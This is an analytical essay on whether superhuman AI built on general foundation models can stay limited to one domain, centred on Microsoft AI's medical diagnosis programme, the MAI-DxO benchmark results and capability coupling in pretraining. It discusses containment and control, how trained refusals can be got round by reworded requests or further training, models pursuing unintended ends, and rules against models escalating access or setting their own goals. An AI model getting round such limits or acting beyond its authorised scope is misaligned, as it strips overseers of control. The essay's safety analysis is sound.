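# Whether superhuman AI can stay limited to one domain when it is built on a general foundation model

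## What a domain limit is, and what Microsoft claims for it

A domain-limited AI system performs well in one field, such as medical diagnosis, and poorly or not at all outside it. Older systems had this limit without anyone planning it. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster cannot draft a contract, because its programmers built it only to play chess. Developers now build most systems on foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which they train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A medical product built on such a model starts with considerable ability in law, chemistry and programming.

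Whether a developer can keep such a system narrow while making it better than any human in its field became a practical question in November 2025. That month Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, set up a team to make AI "vastly more capable than humans in certain domains", as Reuters reported in *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division and co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that specialist systems would be far less dangerous than a general one. If he is right, patients could have much of the benefit of very advanced AI before anyone has worked out how to control a general superhuman machine. Otherwise, a regulator would learn little about a system's dangers from its being labelled "medical".

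### From a general model to a medical one

Developers make a foundation model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or of some other data, across a huge and mixed collection of books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. It picks up subjects without being taught them individually, because predicting the next word of a cardiology paper well requires some knowledge of cardiology, and the same goes for a programming manual or a chemistry textbook. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

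Next, in post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves and what it does best by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding answers that meet some standard. A company that wants a medical model can focus most of its effort here, using clinical cases and corrections from doctors. Post-training is small compared with pretraining, and teaching a model medicine is not the same as removing its other abilities.

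A third layer, called an orchestrator, may sit on top. This is software that assigns roles to one or more models, asks them questions, calls tools and combines the answers. Microsoft's best-known medical system, MAI-DxO, is an orchestrator. King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published case records. An orchestrator built only for medicine can still call entirely general models.

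"Superhuman" and "superintelligent" also mean different things. A system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best people do, whatever its ability at other tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. Superintelligence also implies breadth. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), the essay that launched the programme, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as the point at which it can go far beyond that performance. Suleyman also says such a system has an open-ended ability of "learning to learn". By those definitions, a superintelligence confined to one domain is close to a contradiction in terms, so Microsoft's proposal for medicine is better described as superhuman diagnosis.

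Even "superhuman" overstates some of what Suleyman promises. He describes the medical system as having "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", which is a lower bar than being vastly more capable than humans. No single doctor can match a good specialist in every branch of medicine, so perhaps he means that the breadth makes it superhuman. Testing the claim requires knowing whether he means this or better performance than specialists in their own fields.

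### Use, behaviour and ability

A domain is a field of tasks, and someone must define its borders before anyone can test whether a system stays within them. Medicine's borders are harder to define than they seem, because a diagnostician also needs pharmacology, statistics, some genetics, and enough ordinary language to understand a patient's description of pain. Medicine also includes dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the microbiology that helps a doctor treat anthrax overlaps with the microbiology that would help someone spread it.

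Suppose a developer defines the domain anyway, and a hospital installs an assistant for diagnosing the cause of chest pain. The developer can limit the assistant to medicine in quite different ways.

With a use limit, the developer offers or connects the system only for tasks in the domain. The hospital's software sends the model a patient's record and displays a ranked list of possible causes, and the staff cannot type in anything else. The model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email, but the staff cannot ask it for one. The restriction comes from the contract and the way the system is connected, so a thief who copies the model gets access to all its abilities, as does a customer whose developer later adds a general chat window.

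With a behaviour limit, the developer trains the model to decline requests outside its domain. A medical model, for example, would refuse to help a nurse with malicious software. The model still has the ability, so a cleverly worded request may get past the refusal. A little further training may do the same, if done by someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

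An ability limit is the strong case, in which the model cannot do tasks outside the domain well even when someone tries hard to make it. For example, skilled testers could spend a month rewording the chest-pain model's instructions, giving it tools, and training it on sample programs, and it would still produce no working malicious software. Such efforts to bring out a model's best performance are called elicitation. An ability limit means little unless we know how much elicitation it withstands. A limit might hold after a thousand dollars of further training but not after a million, because with enough new data and computing power a developer could teach almost any large network to program from scratch.

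The three limits look identical to the nurse, because in each case she asks for something that is not medicine and does not get it. The difference matters to a thief or a determined misuser, and also if the model itself turns out to pursue ends its developers did not intend. In that last case, a use limit still works to the extent that the restrictions on the model's connections hold. A behaviour limit is less reliable, because it came from the same training that has evidently gone wrong. The weaker limits are still useful to a hospital, which mostly worries about mistakes and idle misuse. A model that can only read records and return a list is a sensible product for those concerns.

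### The claim in Suleyman's essay

Much of Suleyman's essay, published on 6 November 2025, explains why a general superintelligence alarms him, and he offers the domain limit as a way around the problem. He divides the problem into containment, which means securing and controlling a system, and alignment, which means making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He argues that a machine designed to keep getting smarter than people would need both. Because it could keep improving itself, its makers would have to repeat the work "in perpetuity", as would every other company and government, "and that's before we even deal with the bad actors".

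He concedes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer to this question", and asks anyone who finds this overly dramatic to send a rebuttal. He also admits to what he calls a collective action problem, in which developers of less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to move faster and operate more freely than a company that accepts limits.

His alternative is a family of systems that "tend towards the domain specific". He writes that because he envisages humanist superintelligence as "a more focused series of domain specific superintelligences", it "poses less severe alignment or ...". That is nearly the whole case in the essay. He also cites MAI-DxO's diagnostic score, but the score bears on whether AI can diagnose, not on whether a machine that diagnoses superbly is easier to contain. For that claim, he offers a plausible intuition rather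 than an argument.

The strength of the claim also varies. "Less severe" is modest, and so is the hope near the end of the essay that systems "optimized for specific domains" can avoid some of the risks. Elsewhere in the essay, Suleyman promises all the benefits of science without the "uncontrollable risks", and he told Reuters that specialist models could reach superhuman performance with "virtually no existential risk whatsoever", meaning virtually no danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A developer could fulfill the modest version by taking ordinary care in how it connects its products. The version he gave Reuters is close to absolute, and to support it Microsoft would need to know a great deal about what its specialist models cannot do.

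Suleyman describes humanist superintelligence as always serving human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research", so he needs a limit that works even if alignment is unsolved. An ability limit could do this, at least in part, because if a model cannot plan a cyberattack, its makers do not need to know how to make it unwilling to. A very tight use limit might also work. A behaviour limit cannot, because training a model to decline tasks reliably, under pressure and in situations its trainers did not foresee, is one of the main unsolved problems in alignment research. If Microsoft's medical system turns out to be a general model with only a behaviour limit, its safety will depend on the research Suleyman hoped to do without.

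He also conflates two restrictions. The systems he wants are domain specific and have "real restrictions on autonomy", meaning that they do not act for long on their own or set their own goals. But a developer could restrict the autonomy of a general model too, by only letting it answer questions. If most of the safety comes from restricting autonomy, the domain limit adds little to it.

### The general models in the programme

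Suleyman names three areas in which humanist superintelligence will matter: medicine, clean energy, and "an AI companion for everyone". Only medicine is a field as a university or licensing board would define one. The companion is meant to help people learn, act, get things done and feel supported. It will also share their mental load and adapt to each student's curriculum. It is hard to think of a task that falls outside this description. Clean energy is also broader than it sounds, because he includes new materials, batteries, the electricity grid, supply chains, carbon removal and fusion.

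Some of Microsoft AI's own models are general. The menu on the web page of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* lists models for transcription, images and voice, which are narrow in function, alongside MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model "built for the complex problems that matter most" and promoted for its results on a software engineering test. At a staff meeting on 15 October 2026, Suleyman said the company had a stronger pretrained base model than the one beneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the computing power to train it, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which relays a report by Business Insider. Microsoft made the comparison privately, so the claim deserves some caution. It still shows that the company is trying to build a strong general model, because the tests he cited measure how well a system predicts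 patterns in information, and a lead on those is a lead in general pretraining.

The ambition goes back to the launch. Suleyman said in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that he wanted a team culture "focused on developing the absolute frontier". Until shortly before, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and had capped the size of the models it could train, which he called "a big limitation". A company that wanted only specialist models might have minded the research ban less. The size cap would still have hurt it if building a superb specialist requires a very large general model.

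His statements are hardest to reconcile on self-improvement. He told Reuters that Microsoft was not chasing an "infinitely capable generalist" because he doubted that anyone could control autonomous, self-improving machines. In an interview about the same launch, reported in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he said that performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". He may have meant something milder, such as the example under discussion, letting models learn on their own under supervision. A year later, in November 2026, he was describing AI that improves AI as a dangerous capability, according to Abhijith's *Really, really nervous* (2026), which also noted that Microsoft had not slowed down.

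Most of this would be consistent if Microsoft trained one strong general base and derived specialists from it, each with its own post-training, orchestrator and restrictions. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman has described the company's new models as building blocks for superintelligence, and Microsoft is collaborating with the Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, on a healthcare foundation model that draws on patients' records over time, genomics and other clinical data. The name "healthcare foundation model" would fit a model trained on clinical data alone, which may be narrow by construction, or a general base with clinical data added, which would have whatever capabilities the base has.

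A series of specialists can together form a general system. Suleyman expects AI to change work at large. In a June 2026 interview, reported in *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca* (Llopart, 2026), he said superintelligence was near and would redefine people's tasks rather than abolish their jobs. A diagnostic tool would not do that to the whole labour market. A specialist for every occupation might, but if a single orchestrator can call them all, its owner has a general system, whatever the limits on each part.

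In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company rejects a race towards a general-purpose superintelligence that could get round human safeguards, and accepts that it may have to sacrifice generality, autonomy or capability. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* interprets this as accepting a narrower, safer system in order to stay in control. The 2025 essay had the same idea, but the domain limit is now one of several things for which the company might give up generality.

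The rules mostly concern authority. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must stay within their authorised scope, may not start goals of their own or escalate their access, and should have only the access a task requires. Customers can configure a model for their own setting but cannot switch off the core prohibitions, which cover help with weapons, offensive hacking and the like. Limited access is a use limit and a trained refusal is a behaviour limit, but neither removes an ability. Microsoft expects some authorised organisations, for example in defensive security or dual-use science, may need capabilities that ordinary configuration does not provide. A hospital could build a decent use limit out of these rules. But Help Net Security also reports that Microsoft has not yet trained any current model on the code, and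 that a revised version should guide development from 2027, so for now the code is a statement of what the company intends.

Since October 2026, Microsoft's statements have focused more on control and the moral status of AI than on domains. In a post on 1 November, Suleyman repeated that current systems are not conscious and have no claim to rights. *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), the Los Angeles Times report on that post, defines superintelligence as a system better than the best humans at all tasks, and says Microsoft is also building towards it, in a form that people can control. Two days later, *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, defended the term. On 23 November, Suleyman backed a transparency initiative at OpenAI and said that everyone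 in the industry was working to build safe AGI that truly benefits people, according to Sina's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026). He defines AGI as matching people at all tasks, so this would imply that Microsoft is also building a system that is not limited to one domain, but a Chinese paraphrase of a friendly post on X is weak evidence.

Limits also have a more mundane motive. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* argues that Microsoft's customers are not asking for superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that was superhumanly reliable. The article also warns about today's foundation models: "If it were predictable, it wouldn't be powerful." This is a journalist's remark, not a measured result, but if it is even partly true, it counts against the hope of keeping a general model's power in one field while removing its abilities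 in others.

### Four claims in one

"Domain specific superintelligence" combines four claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

1. The skill can be superhuman. The test is a comparison with good specialists, under conditions in which the specialists can work as they normally do, on cases the model has not met in training. Suleyman did not say in 2025 that Microsoft had got there. He told Reuters that it had a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years, and that the effort would still require breakthroughs.

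2. A developer can have the skill without general ability. It might train a specialist on medical data and nothing else, or remove the unwanted abilities from a general model afterwards. Either way the result has to diagnose about as well as a general model does. If it diagnoses much worse, the developer faces a choice between the skill and the limit, and the market will have views on which to keep.

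3. Somebody can verify the limit. That means an outsider, with enough access and enough elicitation, can tell a model that lacks an ability from one that declines to show it. The developer has to have said where the domain ends, too. Microsoft has met a version of this difficulty with its code of conduct: among the questions it put to the public, according to Help Net Security, is whether concepts such as "human flourishing" are concrete enough to evaluate.

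4. The limit lowers the risk. The fair comparison is with a general model under the same restrictions on autonomy, since otherwise the domain limit takes credit for the other safeguards. It also matters whether one counts the product or the company. A narrow medical assistant may be quite safe while the general base model from which its makers derived it sits on the same company's servers, with every ability intact.

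Some of these claims can hold without the others. In the Reuters interview, Suleyman alluded to AlphaFold, DeepMind's family of models for predicting protein structures, as an example of a safe specialist. AlphaFold supports the first two claims well, because DeepMind trained it for one scientific problem and it never had a general assistant's abilities to lose. It supports Microsoft's medical plan only as far as diagnosis resembles protein folding. AlphaFold predicts a structure from an amino-acid sequence, and a laboratory can check the result. A doctor has to work with a patient who describes symptoms vaguely, leaves things out and may have two illnesses at once, and much of the skill is deciding what to ask next. Microsoft's medical effort, according to Reuters, relies on AI that reasons through problems, and its general models are also that kind of AI.

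## Where the diagnostic skill of Microsoft's medical system comes from

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is Microsoft's best evidence that AI can be superhuman at medicine, yet it contains no medical model. The version that Microsoft's researchers described in *Science* on 22 October 2026 earned its headline scores with GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI. Its diagnostic skill could come from GPT-5 itself or from the software that Microsoft built around it. The researchers also tested several general models without the orchestrator, which allows a rough estimate of how much each part contributes.

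### A test in which the doctor has to ask

Exams for medical AI have usually given the model a tidy summary of a patient and a list of possible answers. AI now gets full marks on these exams, according to Dominic King, head of Microsoft AI's health unit. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said in Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

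*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the harder test that Microsoft built instead. The test, called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, turns each of 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into a kind of interview. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. The diagnoses range from common illnesses such as Covid-19 pneumonia to rare ones such as low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a teratoma, a type of tumour. The doctor or model being tested starts with two or three sentences about the case. One case opens with a woman of 29 whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The doctor or model can then ask about her history, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis, but gets only one attempt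 at the diagnosis.

A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the complete case file and answers the player's requests. It reveals only what a clinician could have learned from that question or test. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work", so the player has to order a specific test such as a complete blood count. If the player asks for a test that the published case never mentioned, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. In early trials, doctors and models often asked for such tests, and the answer "not available" revealed that they were on the wrong track. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave the diagnosis away.

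OpenAI's o3 model then marks the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A four or five counts as correct, meaning treatment would be largely the same as for the true disease. Since o3 was also the model behind the best-scoring player, the researchers had good reason to check its marking. Microsoft's own physicians re-marked 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with o3 on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought its mark was too low.

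Every step also costs money. A round of questions is charged as a $300 visit, and tests are charged at the prices a large American health system listed in 2023. Without prices, a player could order every scan and biopsy in the hospital. These charges make up the patient's bill, which some press reports of the later study mistakenly describe as the cost of running the AI. The computing cost about 15 cents a case.

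### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO takes this test as a panel of five doctors, all played by a single language model in the 2025 design. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and their probabilities, and updates it after every finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diseases. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship" proposes cheaper tests when they would work as well and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much. "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives its diagnosis.

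Nori and colleagues give an example of the difference this makes. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after drinking hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixated on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons inside the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

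Hardly any of the panel's procedure is specific to medicine. A mechanic or a detective would also benefit from keeping several explanations open, looking for evidence against the leading one and keeping costs down. Physicians helped to design the roles, but the facts about diseases, drugs and tests come from whichever model is playing them. Some of the useful facts are not very medical either. Solving the hand sanitiser case required knowing that hand sanitiser contains alcohol and that someone in withdrawal might drink it.

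The researchers did not change the weights of any model. They developed the orchestrator mostly on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and then ran it on models from other companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on average. King and Nori present being able to combine or swap models as an advantage, and it probably is one for a hospital. It also means that MAI-DxO is at most a use limit on the general model it runs on.

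### The scores in 2025 and 2026

In the June 2025 preprint, o3 without the orchestrator correctly diagnosed 78.6% of the 304 cases at $7,850 a case. Adding the orchestrator raised accuracy to 81.9% and cut the cost to $4,735. Running several panels in parallel and choosing among their answers reached 85.5% at $7,184, and a setting with a budget reached 79.9% at about $2,400. Twenty-one generalist physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 19.9% at $2,963 a case, which was more than the budgeted setting cost but less than half the cost of the most accurate one.

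That comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They could not use search engines or other online sources, because the published answers are online. They were asked to complete as many cases as they could, and spent under 12 minutes on each. The doctors also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. That difference probably helped the doctors a little, since the models tended to do better on the recent cases than on the whole set.

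The *Science* study addressed the complaint about references by testing generalist physicians with and without them. With GPT-5, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of 304 cases from the journal, according to Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026). The physicians scored 36.1% when they could consult reference materials and 22.3% when they could not. Access to references raised their score by nearly 14 points, so part of the system's advantage is probably recall, but most of the gap remained even when they had references.

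The study also added 325 patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80.3% of these and the physicians 46.8%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reported that the doctors had reference libraries for the emergency cases as well, and that Microsoft puts the cost of the system's tests at a third to a half of theirs. The smaller lead here is more persuasive than the larger one on the journal cases, because these are ordinary hospital admissions, while the journal picked its cases for teaching.

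### How much the general model supplies

The most useful figures in the *Science* study got less attention than the headline ones. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays TechCrunch's report, GPT-5 with only a short, basic prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases, with tests costing an estimated $8,400 a case. The orchestrator raised the score by about four points and cut the cost of tests by about $3,000 a case. Inc. Russia and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* carry the same numbers and add those for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The three accounts are so similar that they probably count as only one confirmation.

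MAI-DxO with GPT-5 scored 83.2, beating the doctors who had references by 47.1 points. GPT-5 alone beat them by 42.8 points, so the general model accounts for about 91% of the lead. The same calculation gives quite different shares for the other two models.

| Model, on the journal cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Orchestrator's gain | Bare model's share of the lead over doctors with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
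| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 points | about 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 points | about 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 23 points | about 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper Google model, gained the most from the orchestrator but still scored about ten points below GPT-5 working alone. In the preprint, too, changing the model raised scores more than adding the orchestrator. GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model before its reasoning models, scored 49.3%, and o3 scored 29 points higher. The best orchestrator setting added seven points to o3's score.

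The orchestrator contributed almost nothing on the emergency cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at similar cost, and Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reported almost no difference for GPT-5 either. Nearly all of the 33.5-point lead over the emergency doctors therefore comes from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sells for general use.

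In 2025 Suleyman credited the system's orchestration. *Microsoft's new AI tool may be four times better at detecting disease* reports that he told Wired "this orchestration mechanism" would bring Microsoft closer to medical superintelligence. By October 2026 the researchers had acknowledged in their own study that the accuracy gains came largely from the power of the underlying language models, according to Infobae. Separate research from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston supports their conclusion. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual patients from Beth Israel's emergency department, where researchers graded its diagnoses at three points from triage to admission. The model also beat the earlier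 GPT-4.

Responding to this split, a Microsoft spokesperson said that gains naturally shrink as models approach a theoretical maximum, and that the orchestrator's job is to balance accuracy against cost. The point about cost is fair, since taking $3,000 off an $8,400 bill would matter to a hospital even if accuracy stayed the same. The theoretical maximum is a weaker explanation for the small gains. If 83% were close to the maximum for the journal cases, GPT-5.5 could not have reached almost 87% on them. If nearness to a maximum were the main reason, the orchestrator should remove a similar share of each model's errors, but it removed about a fifth of GPT-5's, two-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and more than half of GPT-5.5's.

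### What the split cannot settle

The 91% is GPT-5's share of MAI-DxO's lead over one group of doctors, so it changes with the group. Measured against the doctors without references, GPT-5's share is about 93%. If a team of specialists had taken the test and scored 70%, GPT-5 alone would have led them by 8.9 points and MAI-DxO by 13.2, and GPT-5's share would have been about two-thirds with no change in either system. The orchestrator's gain in points does not depend on the doctors, so it is a better measure of how often the orchestrator turns a wrong answer into a right one.

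GPT-5.5 scored about seven points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5, when each model worked alone, but nearly four points higher when each used the orchestrator. Microsoft's five roles don't add medical knowledge, so GPT-5.5 probably knew enough already and the short prompt failed to bring it out, perhaps because the model settled on a diagnosis too early. If so, the orchestrator's 15-point gain comes from better elicitation, and both of GPT-5.5's scores in the table rest on the model's own medical knowledge.

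Nori and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2025. They suspected that post-training for general use leaves models with habits that suit a general assistant better than a diagnostician, and that the orchestrator helps override them. If they are right, a better plain prompt could also close some of the gap without a panel. Microsoft's baseline prompt was a few lines long and covered only the model's role as a diagnostic assistant, the format for its requests, and the need to ask enough to reach a diagnosis. A competent hospital team would write a longer one, which would probably raise the bare model's share.

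MAI-DxO scored four points higher than GPT-5 alone while spending less on tests, about $5,400 per patient compared with $8,400. At equal spending, its gain might well have been larger. In the preprint, several panels running in parallel beat o3 alone by seven points while spending slightly less, which gives a rough idea of how much larger. The orchestrator's contribution to accuracy is real but small compared with the 59 points by which o3 already led the doctors.

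The split also doesn't show how GPT-5 acquired its skill. "General model" describes what GPT-5 can be used for, and OpenAI may have included a lot of medical material in its post-training. Changing the prompts around a finished model cannot separate what it learned from broad pretraining from what it learned later from clinical examples. Nor can it show that diagnosis at this level requires a general model. Testing that would require training a model on medicine alone and giving it the same cases. The *Science* figures still complicate Microsoft's case, because the superhuman scores it has published so far came mainly from models with no domain limit and improved most when the general model improved.

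### The doctors, the cases and the missing patients

MAI-DxO beat generalists working alone, who in the 2025 study were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists. These doctors would normally make an initial assessment of patients like those in the journal and then refer them to a specialist. A patient with an undiagnosed cancer, for instance, would go to an oncologist, who would order tests that a family doctor rarely orders. No specialists or teams took part in either study. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of such cases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with a whole hospital team instead.

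Microsoft's researchers attribute the system's success to its breadth, since a frontier model combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This breadth is within medicine, so it does not require an ability to write software. Suleyman's term "superhuman" remains ambiguous, however, because nobody has tested whether the system beats a cardiologist on the heart cases.

The emergency results are less open to this objection, because assessing whoever comes in is a generalist's job. However, all 325 patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them. As Nori and colleagues point out, the journal cases include no healthy patients and none with a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have. Doctors spend much of an ordinary week reassuring people and sending them home. A system that had learned to expect a rare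 disease in every sore throat would harm these patients and still score very well on the journal cases.

The format also suits language models because the test is entirely in text. The player reads a written report of a scan, not the scan itself. The gatekeeper answers questions about the patient in clear clinical language, whereas real patients forget things, contradict themselves and leave out what embarrasses them. A doctor can also learn a lot from how someone walks into the room, which a text-only test leaves out. Neither set of cases requires following a patient over months.

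The cases had all been published already, so a developer could have trained a model on them in some form, even though the journal keeps them behind a paywall. In 2025 the researchers checked for memorisation by holding back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on these as on the rest, but this check covers only the 2025 models. The *Science* study seems to have used the same 304 cases, since the number matches. If so, GPT-5.5 could have seen all of them before its release in 2026. Its score of only 72% when used alone is some evidence that it had not memorised the answers. Microsoft plans to release the benchmark as open source, which will let other researchers check for memorisation but also make it easier for future models to learn the cases.

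A hospital trial should be more informative than another simulation. Microsoft will test MAI-DxO with Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients there will go through triage, tests and treatment as usual, and those who consent will also receive the system's recommendations. The researchers will compare these with the doctors' decisions. King told The Verge that the trial could start within months, according to Spider's Web. Google has already tested its own system, AMIE, in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched, Inc. Russia reported.

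### The Mayo Clinic model

Microsoft's other medical project could change where the diagnostic skill comes from. Mayo Clinic (2026) announced on 2 June 2026 that it and Microsoft were developing a frontier model "purpose-built for healthcare". Mayo contributes clinical expertise and patient records without identifying details, and Microsoft contributes engineering and computing. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own clinics, where staff can keep testing and correcting it. Microsoft plans to sell access through its Azure cloud service. Suleyman told TechCrunch that the release is due in 2027. According to Infobae, he presents the work as an advantage over laboratories that focus on general models.

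The announcement does not make clear whether Microsoft will build its model from clinical data alone or from a general base model. "Purpose-built" could describe either approach, or pretraining on a broad mixture with far more medical data than usual. Microsoft contrasts healthcare AI with general-purpose models because healthcare needs clinical context, governance and validation in practice, but a developer could add all of these to a general model.

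The stated goals for the model suggest, though not conclusively, that it has a general base. Mayo wants it to support "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning" and to serve patients and consumers as well as clinicians. Such a model has to understand how ordinary people describe their symptoms and explain treatments in plain words, and the usual way to get that ability is to pretrain on a lot of ordinary text. Microsoft also has a strong general model of its own, and adapting it would be cheaper than training a new one from scratch.

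A narrower model would better suit one of Suleyman's hopes for 2027, a system that uses a patient's medical record to predict how their condition will develop. A record is a sequence of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and a model could in principle learn to predict the next entry from millions of such sequences without training on novels or programming manuals. Such a model would have little ability outside medicine to limit, but it would be a less capable product than the one Mayo describes because it could not hold a conversation.

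Selling access through Azure also weakens the limit on use. MAI-DxO's software controls the model's input and the form of its answer, but an outside organisation that calls a model directly normally writes its own prompts. If the Mayo model starts from a general base, a customer could ask it for a contract or a computer program, and only its post-training or a filter in Microsoft's service would prevent it from answering. Testing the finished model on ordinary programming problems would give a quick first clue to its origins, since a model trained only on clinical data should fail nearly all of them.

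## Why abilities rise together in general pretrained models

Microsoft's medical scores improved most when the underlying general model improved, and general models seldom improve at only one thing. The models that got better at diagnosis also got better at mathematics and programming. Coupling is this tendency of abilities in different domains to rise and fall together. If coupling is strong, a developer who improves a general model until it diagnoses better than any doctor will also make it a better hacker. Coupling could arise because the abilities share parts of the network. It could also arise because the same few companies improve all of them in the same years, in which case the abilities would be much easier to separate.

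### One network and one objective

A pretrained model has a single set of weights and a single measure of success. At each position in the training text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Write θ for the weights, and p for the share of the corpus that comes from each field. Pretraining then lowers the total error

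L(θ) = p_med × L_med(θ) + p_law × L_law(θ) + p_code × L_code(θ) + …

where each L on the right is the average error in one field. The same θ appears in every term, so no part of the network belongs to medicine by design. At each step, training moves the weights in a direction that is the weighted sum of the directions that would help each field. Where the fields pull the same way, their pulls add up. A change that helps only with cardiology counts for no more than cardiology's share of the corpus.

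Training therefore favours abilities that help in many fields. Suppose a case report describes a patient with chest pain whose troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is normal on two tests, so the doctors look for a cause in the lungs. On a programmers' forum, someone finds no trace of a request in the server's log and concludes that the browser or the network is at fault. Predicting either passage well requires following an argument in which evidence rules out one explanation and makes another more likely. Learning this separately for medicine and for software would use more of a network's weights and give it less practice at each.

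We should expect a model to share much of its reading, inference, planning and use of evidence across fields, while its factual knowledge stays more separate, because facts from one field often don't help in another. Knowing how to interpret a cardiac troponin test, for example, doesn't help anyone debug a server.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives a plausible explanation of why models trained on internet text gain many abilities together. The text records the products of human thinking, such as political arguments, mathematical reasoning and historical recall, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling those products in every field. This doesn't prove that the network reuses the same machinery across fields, since a large enough network could learn to rule out explanations separately in each one.

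### What models take from their training documents

One way to look for shared machinery is to trace a model's answers back to its training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions in simple mathematics, covering two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, and linear equations. They then estimated the influence of each document in a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, meaning how much more likely an answer would become if the document had counted slightly more in training. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model without each document, so they approximated it from how the document would shift the weights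 and how sensitive the answer is to that shift.

The models mostly drew on different documents for different factual questions. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. Answers to the reasoning questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence the others, and many of the top documents showed how to do the calculation with a formula or code. The models also relied less on any single document when reasoning.

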